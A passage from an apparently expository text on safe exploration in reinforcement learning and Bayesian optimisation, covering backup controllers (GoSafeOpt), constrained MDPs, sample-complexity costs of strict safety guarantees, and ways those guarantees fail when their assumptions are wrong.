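If a search knows a policy that leads back from the current state, it can start a controller it is unsure about and switch to the known policy before it is too late. The known policy is then a backup controller. *GoSafe* applies this idea to robots, but it has to explore states and controller settings together, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, removed that limit by collecting backups from ordinary safe trials:

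1. The search runs SafeOpt from the seed and records every state the robot passes through. If a controller carried the robot safely onward from some state, it will do so again, however the robot got there. It is therefore a backup for that state.
2. When the safe set stops growing, the search picks a controller outside it and starts a trial from the usual position.
3. At each measurement, it compares the current state $x$ with the recorded states. The trial continues only if some recorded state $x_s$ has a backup whose margin is at least $l$, where
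$$l\ge L_x\big(\lVert x-x_s\rVert+\Xi\big).$$
Here $L_x$ limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest the robot can move before the next measurement.
4. If no recorded state passes, the backup with the largest remaining margin takes over, and the search marks the controller as failed.
5. If the trial finishes without a takeover, the controller is safe and becomes a new seed.

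Suppose a backup keeps a robot arm at least 10 centimetres from a wall, the arm moves at most 2 centimetres between measurements, and $L_x=1$. Then the trial can continue while the arm is within 8 centimetres of the recorded state.

On the dial from the earlier sections, GoSafeOpt can skip the catastrophic gap and try setting 6.5 directly. The robot starts every trial in the same position, so it can go from setting 0 to setting 6.5 without passing through setting 4. If the robot stays close to recorded states throughout the trial of 6.5, the search has a seed beyond the gap. The search may also start a trial of setting 4 and interrupt it when the robot leans too far. The earlier proof that no search can safely leave its reachable safe set assumed that each trial was a single step that could not be interrupted.

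The method can still miss good controllers. A controller that makes the robot lunge and then recover may pass through states with no backup, so the search would stop it. *GoSafe* guarantees finding the best controller only if the robot's whole path under that controller stays within states that have a known backup.

*GoSafe* tests its method on a Furuta pendulum, the balancing rod described earlier. The method ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt, used 100 more to map the recoverable states, and then searched more widely. Most of the later trials ended with a takeover, but the search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the rod never fell. An optimiser that discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

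Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with seven joints. In one simulated task, it reached a separate safe region that SafeOpt missed. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, 99.9% of its trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. About four of the 4,000 trials were therefore unsafe, so at least one run exceeded a failure budget of zero. All the unsafe trials happened during ordinary SafeOpt steps, not during the interrupted trials. On the real arm, which had to follow a path near a wall, all 150 trials were safe. If these trials were independent, the risk per trial was below 2% with 95% confidence.

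Interruption prevents harm only when there is enough warning. An electrical short circuit can destroy a motor between two measurements, and a coding agent cannot recall an email it has sent. The monitor also has to measure the relevant state. If it records joint angles but not motor temperature, a safe state and an unsafe one can look identical.

Accumulated harm is another exception, which Sukhija and colleagues exclude by assumption. Suppose a motor can take 100 units of wear in a trial. An uncertain controller causes 70 units before the backup takes over, and the backup causes another 40. Each amount is safe alone, but the total of 110 exceeds the limit.

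### Average harm and single catastrophes

Much of the recent work uses a different safety requirement, the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost $c$ that measures harm, and the expected total over a trial, or episode, must stay within a budget $d$:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

This constraint limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose a scratch has a cost of 1, a crash has a cost of 100, and the limit is 1. A policy that scratches the robot once every episode meets the constraint. So does a policy that has a 1% chance of crashing in each episode and otherwise does no harm, even though it will probably crash at least once in 100 episodes.

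A ban on any single catastrophe instead requires the safety score to stay at or above its threshold in every state the agent visits.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) presents SageMPC, a method that guarantees this stronger form with a chosen probability over a whole run. SageMPC extends SafeMDP to continuous movement, such as steering a car among unknown obstacles. It sends the car only to places the car can reach safely and return from, but it requires knowing in advance how the car responds to its controls.

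Current methods cannot turn the average constraint into a ban by giving a catastrophe a cost of 1, everything else a cost of 0, and setting the budget to zero, because they need some slack. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a starting policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some positive amount $\Delta$. Costs cannot be negative, so the budget must be positive.

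Even a tiny budget is impractical. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws many possible models of how the robot moves and requires a policy to meet a tightened constraint in all of them. At least one model has to match reality to within an error $\zeta$, where

$$\zeta<\frac{\sigma_w\,\Delta}{\sqrt{d_x}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}.$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances, $d_x$ the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps and $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step. With $\sigma_w=0.1$, four state variables, 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a budget of one in a million, the error must be below $5\times10^{-12}$.

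### Results from 2026

The average constraint does make it possible to learn large neural-network policies on real machines without knowing their dynamics. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduced an algorithm that uses optimistic predictions of the system's behavior to look for rewards and pessimistic ones to check the constraints. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a backup and handles accumulated cost directly. Its method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

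For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may take an action with a predicted remaining cost of 5 but not one with a predicted remaining cost of 7. In the wear example, the cautious policy would have taken over before the controller used 70 units.

Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five runs, SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. In simulation, it met the constraints in all five tasks where the robot moved differently from the one used to train the cautious policy. But Wendl and colleagues estimated the simulated costs by averaging over batches of 128 trajectories, which can hide one very bad trajectory.

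Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on a similar car, starting from real driving data. They set a limit on the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions with the obstacle. In three runs, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and kept within this limit, while the car lost more energy under a version that checked only the average prediction of its models. Such a limit is acceptable when a small car hits a tyre, but not if the obstacle is a person.

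Two later theoretical safety guarantees also have limits. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, but one of its theorems allows policies run during an initial estimation phase to violate the constraint by a bounded amount, and guarantees safety only for the later policies. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers every policy the algorithm runs. Each update uses at most half of the safety margin established with high confidence. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-T\delta$ over $T$ iterations, so the user has to divide the accepted risk among the iterations.

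The methods differ in what they have to learn and in what they guarantee:

| Method | What it has to learn | What stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Which states are safe | Every state visited |
| GoSafeOpt | Which controllers are safe | Every moment of every trial |
| SageMPC | Where the obstacles are | Every moment of the run |
| SOOPER, SBSRL | How the system moves | The expected cost of each episode |

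Only the first three rows have the right form for a failure budget of zero. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave constraints on individual states to future work.

### What open-ended search can use

Returnability carries over to any search that has to continue after each trial. Before running a candidate, the user can ask whether the next trial will still be possible. For example, a walking robot may need enough battery power to get back to its charger, even if running out would not damage it.

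Interrupting a trial and handing control to a backup controller can carry over to open-ended search where harm develops slowly and a backup exists. The archive of a diversity search could supply many backups, since each stored controller has already taken the robot safely through a series of states. However, novelty search would trigger frequent takeovers because new behaviour tends to lead away from those recorded states. Each interrupted trial would also give the search only a partial description of the candidate's behaviour.

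A cautious baseline policy is useful for the same reason, and it does not have to perform well. For a walking robot, it might be a controller that lowers the body to the ground. The user has to check that it works when it takes over in the middle of another controller's movement, since lowering the body is safe from a standstill but perhaps not from a jump.

The assumption of a fixed state space does not carry over as easily. All these methods describe the agent with the same variables throughout. A coding agent that writes itself a new tool can take actions and cause effects that no earlier trial recorded, so being close to a recorded state no longer shows that a backup will work.

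Repeated resets are another obstacle. GoSafeOpt starts every trial from the same known position, and SOOPER and SBSRL start a new episode after each attempt. Somebody may have to carry a physical robot back to its starting position thousands of times. Software in a sandbox is easy to reset by restoring a saved copy, but that does not undo anything the agent did outside the sandbox. SafeMDP needs no resets because the rover travels from one measurement to the next, but it relies on a known map of possible moves.

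Open-ended search also changes its task as it runs. GoSafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on the safety scores, not the objective, so it still holds when the goal changes but may not when the surroundings change. In evolving obstacle courses like POET's, for example, a backup that restores a robot's balance on flat ground may fail on a slope. Each new course therefore needs its own safe seed and record of backups, unless the user can show that the old ones still work.

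## What a level of confidence costs

Ecoffet and colleagues asked what resources a search would need to avoid catastrophic candidates with a guaranteed level of confidence. The guarantee requires extra evaluations and knowledge available before the first trial, such as a safe seed or a Lipschitz bound. It also keeps the search from reaching some good candidates. The level of confidence has surprisingly little effect on the number of evaluations, while small margins and missing knowledge have a much larger effect.

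### How many evaluations SafeOpt needs

Sui and colleagues prove a limit on how long SafeOpt takes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate it can safely reach. In the notation used earlier, it needs at most $t$ trials, where $t$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}\ \ge\ \frac{C\,\big(|\bar R(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\eta^{-2})}.$$

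The terms have these meanings:

- $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. The error of an average of $n$ noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes roughly four times as many trials.
- $|\bar R(S_0)|$ is the number of candidates in the reachable safe set. SafeOpt works in stages, and each stage lasts until the safe set grows or there is nothing left to learn. In the worst case every stage adds a single candidate.
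- $\gamma_t$ is the information gain, the most that $t$ trials could reveal about the score. It is small for a smooth function and large for a rugged one.
- $\beta_t$ is the width of the confidence bounds in standard deviations. It depends on the accepted failure probability $\delta$ and on the norm bound $B$.
- $\eta$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose there are 100 reachable candidates, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, and $\beta$ is the 3.5 standard deviations calculated earlier from $B=2$, an information gain of 8 and $\delta=0.01$. Then $C$ is 1.73 and the limit is about 1.7 million trials, or 6.8 million with $\varepsilon=0.05$. Both limits are too low, because the calculation holds the information gain at 8 while it keeps growing during the run. With the wider confidence bounds of the 2015 paper, the first limit becomes 14 trillion.

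These numbers are unsuitable for planning a run because the formula covers the worst function that fits the assumptions. The drone search described earlier found good settings in 30 flights on a grid of 10,000. The formula is more useful for showing how the required number of evaluations grows.

The size of the reachable set becomes a problem when there are many parameters, because the grid grows exponentially with their number. If the reachable share of the grid stays the same, SafeOpt's limit grows at least in proportion to the grid.

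Prajapat and colleagues remove this factor. They show that the squared widths of the confidence intervals, added up over all trials, come to at most $C\beta^2\gamma$. If the search only tries candidates whose interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide, each trial uses up at least $\varepsilon^2$ of that total, so there can be at most

$$\frac{C\,\beta^2\,\gamma}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trials. In the example this is about 17,000. The proof works for any way of choosing among the safe candidates with wide intervals, so an open-ended search could choose the most novel one.

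Extra parameters still increase the number of trials needed, because they raise the information gain. For a common smooth kernel with $d$ parameters, the known upper bound on $\gamma_t$ grows like $(\ln t)^{d+1}$. At 10,000 trials, each added parameter multiplies this bound by about nine. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that any method needs a minimum number of samples to learn how an unknown system moves, by showing that a faster learner would also beat a known lower bound for Gaussian process optimisation.

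The user has to supply some knowledge, such as the norm bound $B$. If the true value is 2 and a cautious user enters 10, $\beta$ rises from 3.5 to 11.5 and the number of trials grows elevenfold. Entering too small a value is worse. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments.

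### The minimum for finding the best safe option

SafeOpt's formula says how many trials are enough. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* proves how many are necessary in a simpler problem.

A scientist compares several drugs. Dose $a$ of drug $i$ has an average benefit of $a\theta_i$ and an average side effect of $a\mu_i$, and the scientist measures both with noise of variance 1. The average side effect must never exceed a known limit. The task is to find the drug with the greatest benefit at its highest safe dose, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$. If the available doses have no upper limit, the expected number of trials is at least

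$$\frac23\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\ \sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1+r_{i^*}^2+r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2},\qquad r_i=\frac{\theta_i}{\mu_i}.$$

Here $i^*$ is the best drug, and $\Delta_i$ is how much less benefit drug $i$ gives at its highest safe dose. The ratio $r_i$ is the benefit per unit of side effect.

The term with 1 in the numerator accounts for the measurements usually needed to tell two options apart. The squared ratios account for those needed to find where the safety threshold lies for each drug. If one unit of side effect comes with two units of benefit, a scientist who misjudges the side effect by 0.01 misjudges the highest safe benefit by 0.02.

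For two drugs with ratios of 2.0 and 1.9, a side-effect limit of 1, and $\delta=0.05$, the difference in benefit is 0.1. The ordinary part requires at least 141 trials, and the safety terms raise the minimum to 1,217.

Even this is optimistic, because the proof lets the scientist use every safe dose from the start. In practice the scientist has to start with low doses and work upwards. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem, in which a telecommunications company tunes the power of its base stations without letting service get too poor. The algorithm first samples only settings known to be safe, until its cautious estimate of the safe region includes the best safe option. This phase adds a separate term to the number of samples.

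Low settings are also slow to learn from. At a tenth of full power, the signal is a tenth as strong but the noise is the same, so measuring the effect equally well takes 100 times as many trials.

### Measuring a small margin

If even the highest available dose is safe, the scientist has to confirm that it is. For this case, the upper bound in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* has an additional term that grows with the inverse square of the distance to the safety limit.

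The reason is again the averaging of noise. To show that a score lies above its threshold when the true margin is $m$ and the noise has standard deviation $\eta$, a user needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\,\eta^2\ln(1/\delta)}{m^2}$$

measurements. With $\eta=1$, the numbers are:

| Margin | $1/m^2$ | At 95% confidence | At 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 600 | 2,760 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 276,000 |

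A margin of 0.1 therefore requires on the order of 100 measurements, and a margin of 0.01 about 10,000, before multiplying by the factor for confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of measurements by 4.6, while making the margin ten times smaller multiplies it by 100.

The search can't collect these measurements by repeatedly trying a doubtful candidate, since the first trial might be catastrophic. It has to measure candidates already known to be safe, to determine how far their safety margins extend.

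In the line example, the margins shrank as the search approached the boundary near 3.43. That example had exact scores. With noise of standard deviation 1, the order of magnitude of the cost at each step would be:

| Trial at | Margin, and new ground cleared | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 3.3 | 0.09 | 123 |
| 3.39 | 0.027 | 1,372 |

Each step is 0.3 times as long as the one before and needs 11 times as many measurements. A search that stops at a margin of 0.1 reaches about 3.29, and one that continues to a margin of 0.01 reaches 3.41. The second search covers 0.13 more units of the dial but needs about 100 times as many measurements for each candidate near the edge. That strip is worth the extra measurements only if the user has a reason to expect something valuable there.

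Taking more measurements will not let the search reach the safe settings from 5 to 8, because they lie outside the reachable safe set. To reach them, the user has to supply more knowledge, such as a second seed or a mentor's answer.

Reaching a given level of confidence takes a different number of samples when only the final answer has to be safe. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three options. The first is clearly the best safe option. The second is nearly as good but very unsafe, and the third is only slightly unsafe but performs badly. The paper's algorithm quickly rejects the second as unsafe and the third as poor, so it never has to determine whether the third is safe, which would be difficult. But it samples all three options to do this, and a search with a failure budget of zero isn't allowed to sample the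 unsafe ones.

### When safe exploration costs almost nothing extra

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict all this. In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent first explores without any reward and must then be able to plan for whatever reward the user chooses. This resembles open-ended search because the agent explores without a fixed goal.

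The agent has to keep the expected cost of every exploration episode within a budget $\tau$, where the total cost of an episode is at most 1. It starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most $\tau-\kappa$, so $\kappa$ is the known slack. Their method, SWEET, works like this:

1. It runs the baseline policy until its model of the environment predicts the cost of that policy accurately enough.
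2. It then considers all policies whose pessimistically estimated cost is within the budget, and runs the one about which the model is most uncertain.
3. It updates the model and repeats step 2 until the remaining uncertainty is small.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, exploring without a safety rule takes about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the rule applies only to the exploration, SWEET needs about

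$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1{\kappa^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the slack of the safest possible policy. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The dependence on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is the same, which is what the title refers to, but the slack still matters:

| Slack of the safest policy, $\Delta$ | Slack of the baseline, $\kappa$ | Episodes compared with no safety rule, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
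|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 500 times as many |

In a version for larger state spaces, one term of the bound grows with $1/\kappa^4$, so halving the slack multiplies that term by 16.

The result also depends on the average-cost constraint, which does not rule out catastrophes, as the previous section explained. In their proof, Huang and colleagues mix the policy the agent is most uncertain about with the baseline until the mixture fits the budget. This limits the agent's uncertainty about policies that would exceed the budget if run alone. With a budget of 0.1 and a baseline cost of 0.05, such a mixture could include a policy that always ends in catastrophe, at a cost of 1, in 5% of episodes.

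Lowering the budget to one in a million would make such mixtures rare. But the slack $\Delta$ cannot exceed the budget, so the factor $1/\Delta^2$ alone would multiply the number of episodes by at least $10^{12}$.

### What a baseline with slack buys

A known safe policy is nevertheless very valuable. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares learning with and without one. If the agent knows a policy that is strictly within the limit, it can avoid all violations with high probability, and its regret over $K$ episodes still grows only as $\sqrt K$, the same order as for methods that allow violations. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the guarantee is only that total violation stays below a fixed bound. These constraints again concern expected cost. According to Huang and colleagues, the regret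 in the first case is proportional to $1/\kappa$, so halving the baseline's slack doubles the regret.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) gives a guarantee closer to what a zero failure budget requires. With high probability, its algorithm meets the constraint at every step of every episode. Its regret grows as the slack shrinks, and a similar lower bound shows that this is unavoidable for any safe algorithm.

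An agent that has to discover the unsafe states by visiting them commits violations in the process. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) proves that, in its setting, any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero must accumulate violations on the order of $\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. With 100 states and a million steps, that is on the order of 10,000 violations. Obtaining a safe seed before the search begins is therefore worth a great deal of effort.

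### Strict and relaxed constraints

A user can also ask how much it costs to forbid even a small excess over the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this for an agent that learns in a simulator and then returns one policy. The policy has to earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. Under the relaxed requirement it may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, and under the strict requirement it may not exceed it at all. With an effective horizon of $H$ steps, and ignoring logarithms, the numbers of samples are

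$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy. The relaxed version costs no more than learning without a constraint. The strict version costs $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much, and a lower bound shows that no method can do fundamentally better.

The slack can be at most $H$, so the extra factor depends on the slack as a share of its maximum. If the safest policy has 10% of the maximum slack, strictness multiplies the number of samples by 100. At 1%, it multiplies the number by 10,000.

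Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtain the same two formulas, counted in episodes, for an agent that learns by acting. Their proof shows where the factor comes from:

1. To be sure of meeting the limit despite errors in its model, the agent aims for a limit that is stricter by some amount $u$.
2. Aiming lower costs at most $uH/\zeta$ in reward, so the agent can afford a $u$ of only about $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$.
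3. The errors in its estimates of cost have to be smaller than $u$. The number of episodes grows with $1/u^2$, which gives the factor $H^2/\zeta^2$.

The same dependence on slack appears in two other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) finds that strict constraints multiply the number of samples by $1/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount on future rewards. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers average reward per step, also has a factor of $1/\zeta^2$ in its bound for strict constraints.

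All four works apply the strict requirement to the policy the agent returns. The 2026 algorithm deliberately underestimates costs while exploring and can exceed the limit during that time. "Zero violation" in such a theorem therefore doesn't mean that the trials were safe.

The number of constraints matters much less. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, consider a relaxed requirement with $N$ constraints and find that the number of samples grows with

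$$\ln\frac{12\,(N+2)\,SAH}{\delta}.$$

For 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, going from one constraint to 100 adds about 20% to the number of samples needed. This logarithmic growth suggests that a user need not leave out a relevant safety score to save samples. However, the agent also violates constraints while it learns.

### Confidence under a model and failure rates shown by testing

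The failure probability $\delta$ usually appears in these formulas as $\ln(1/\delta)$. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% lowers $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.000001 but increases the logarithm only from 3.0 to 13.8, a factor of 4.6.

In SafeOpt the effect can be even smaller. The formula for $\beta$ in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* adds $\ln(1/\delta)$ to the information gain inside a square root. With the values used above, the change widens the confidence bounds from 3.4 to 3.9 standard deviations and increases the number of trials by a third. The original formula instead contains the cube of $\ln(t/\delta)$, so the same change multiplies $\beta^2$ by about nine at trial 1,000.

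This confidence is easy to get because it comes mostly from the model's assumptions. The user assumes that the noise is well behaved and the score is smooth, and the theorem gives the probability of a bad surprise if both hold. That probability does not include the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Testing needs fewer assumptions and many more trials. To show with 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is below $p$, a user needs enough independent failure-free trials to bring $(1-p)^n$ down to 5%, which takes about $3/p$:

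| Catastrophe rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

Still higher confidence requires only 4.6 times as many trials. The number of trials depends more on how low a catastrophe rate must be shown, since each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many. Three million ten-second robot trials, run day and night, would take almost a year. A single catastrophe during those trials would cause harm and raise the number required to about 4.7 million.

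Each of these trials must also expose the candidate to the hazard. Three million walks on a flat floor don't test whether it can handle stairs. A simulator can easily run the trials, but they then measure only the failure rate in the simulator.

The equal split described earlier allowed a risk of one in a million per trial for a run of 10,000 trials. Showing by testing that the risk is that low takes 300 times as many trials as the run itself. A user who cannot allow any failures therefore cannot establish the safety of a long search from experience alone, and needs a model, a confined test or some other argument about the candidates.

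### Which demands are cheap

The table shows how the cost changes when a user asks for more:

| Demand | Effect on the number of trials |
|---|---|
| 100 constraints instead of one, small violations allowed | 1.2 times as many |
| 99.9999% confidence under a model instead of 95% | Up to 4.6 times as many where the bound is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$ |
| Half the error tolerance | About 4 times as many |
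| A failure rate ten times lower, shown by testing | 10 times as many |
| A margin ten times smaller | About 100 times as many |
| A safe region that the assumptions do not connect to a seed | No number is enough |

It makes sense to choose a very small $\delta$ from the start, because it requires few extra trials and a catastrophe would do great harm. The user can save some of these trials by stopping the search well short of the safety boundary. Finding a seed with a wide margin, or a second seed in a different region, will often save more trials than any improvement to the search algorithm.

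## How safety guarantees fail and how to check a run

A guarantee like SafeOpt's holds only if its assumptions are true. If an assumption is wrong, the search keeps classifying candidates as safe until one causes harm. Four such mistakes leave signs that a user can look for during the run.

### A constant set too low

On the dial from the earlier sections, assuming that the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit wrongly cleared the catastrophic setting 4. If the search tries settings 2 and 3 first, though, the score drops by 0.7 over one unit, which the assumed bound rules out, so the user can stop in time. A search that jumps straight from the seed to 4 gets no such warning. It is therefore worth taking shorter steps than the bound allows, at least early on. If measurements can be off by up to $E$, the sign to look for is any pair of trials with

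$$|y_1-y_2|>L\,d(x_1,x_2)+2E.$$

SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a similar constant, the norm bound $B$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when $B$ is wrong. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a true norm of 10 and gave each a threshold that made part of the space unsafe. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. For the versions that used a proper formula for the confidence width, the accepted failure probability was 1%.

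| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width fixed at 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm bound 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm bound 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

When the norm bound was too low, the average violation rate was still within the accepted 1%, but on one function 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, so a user who looks only at the average over test problems would miss the failure.

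Choosing a very large bound is not a good solution, because most runs then never start. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to derive a valid bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. The kernel's length scale, which determines how far apart two candidates can be and still have similar scores, causes similar problems, and violations also occurred when they set it four times too long. The violation rate is unclear because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function.

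### Confidence widths chosen by habit

The first row of the table shows the risk of fixing the width at 2 standard deviations, which is common practice. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each of 100 functions. In 27% of cases on average, the true function left the 2-standard-deviation band somewhere, and the rate varied greatly.

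A fixed width can work well if the experimenter adjusts it until violations stop, but a search that allows no failures cannot be tuned this way. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds that most applications still use a fixed width. It also cites a group that traced safety violations to wrong model settings, and notes that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for an unknown function.

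The sign of a width that is too small is that measured scores fall outside their predicted intervals too often.

### What later work has repaired

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. After a trial at $x$ returns the score $y$, LoSBO clears a candidate $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. On the dial, with a bound of 1 and an error of at most 0.1, a measured score of 2 at the seed clears settings up to 1.9. The Gaussian process only chooses among the cleared candidates, so a badly chosen width can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, safety is certain rather than just probable.

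In the same tests, LoSBO had no violations and only 0.018% of its runs never started, but Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so they did not test LoSBO with a wrong bound. A real user would need to get $L$ from physics or an accurate simulator, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests. The user can't rely on trials to estimate it, because those trials must themselves be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable safe set.

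In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm bound but estimate it during the run. Before each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and sets the bound high enough to cover the norms of nearly all of them. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low twice, well within the permitted 10%. All 30 trials on a real pendulum were safe, but with the settings they used, the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability only $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%. They acknowledge that the method assumes the true function resembles the random ones.

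*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* deals with noise that does not fit SafeOpt's usual model. Tokmak and colleagues' 2026 method avoids the norm bound, but they leave its robustness to a wrong model for future work. Each fix replaces an assumption with one that may be easier to judge, but the user must still decide whether it holds.

### A distance that ignores the danger

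A search can have the right constants and still measure distance in a way that has little to do with danger. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose deviation from its resting point is multiplied by $a$ at every step. A distance based on $a$ puts $a=0.9999$ and $a=1.0001$ very close together, although the deviation dies out with the first and grows without limit with the second. After 100,000 steps, it has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and grown by about the same factor in the second.

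The user can sometimes fix this by changing the score. If the score is the growth per step instead of the final deviation, the two settings' scores differ by only 0.0002, and the score changes gradually as the system approaches instability. For programs, comparing what each version can do, such as delete files or send email, may measure distance better than counting edited lines.

The sign of a bad distance measure is that two supposedly similar candidates differ in score far more than two measurements of the same candidate do. A user can check for this before the real run by applying the smallest possible mutations to known safe candidates in a simulator and recording the largest drop in score.

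### Harms missing from the safety score

The drone search that measured only position error shows how a model can predict its safety score accurately while the drone heads for a crash. No check on the existing scores can reveal a harm that none of them measures. Signs of such a harm include unexpected wear, an unusual smell or noise, or an operator stopping a trial that every score rated as safe. The log should have a place for these observations.

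*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes an omission of this kind in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

### The chance that the model is wrong

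A safety calculation gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that the user needs the overall probability. If the argument is wrong with probability $q$, and the risk of catastrophe is $r$ when it is sound and $w$ when it is wrong, the overall risk is

$$(1-q)\,r+q\,w.$$

Suppose the model gives a risk of one in a million for the whole run, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If the user knows nothing about the risk in that case, $w$ could be as high as 1. The guaranteed bound is then $0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01$, or about 1%. Reducing the risk under the model to one in a billion hardly changes the bound.

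The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. In Fiedler and colleagues' test, the low norm bound caused violations in 13% of runs on the worst function. If that figure applied here, the total risk would be about 0.13%. But the user needs evidence for such a figure, and that evidence is hard to get for errors nobody has thought of.

Several examples suggest that a 1% chance of error is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error,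 the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

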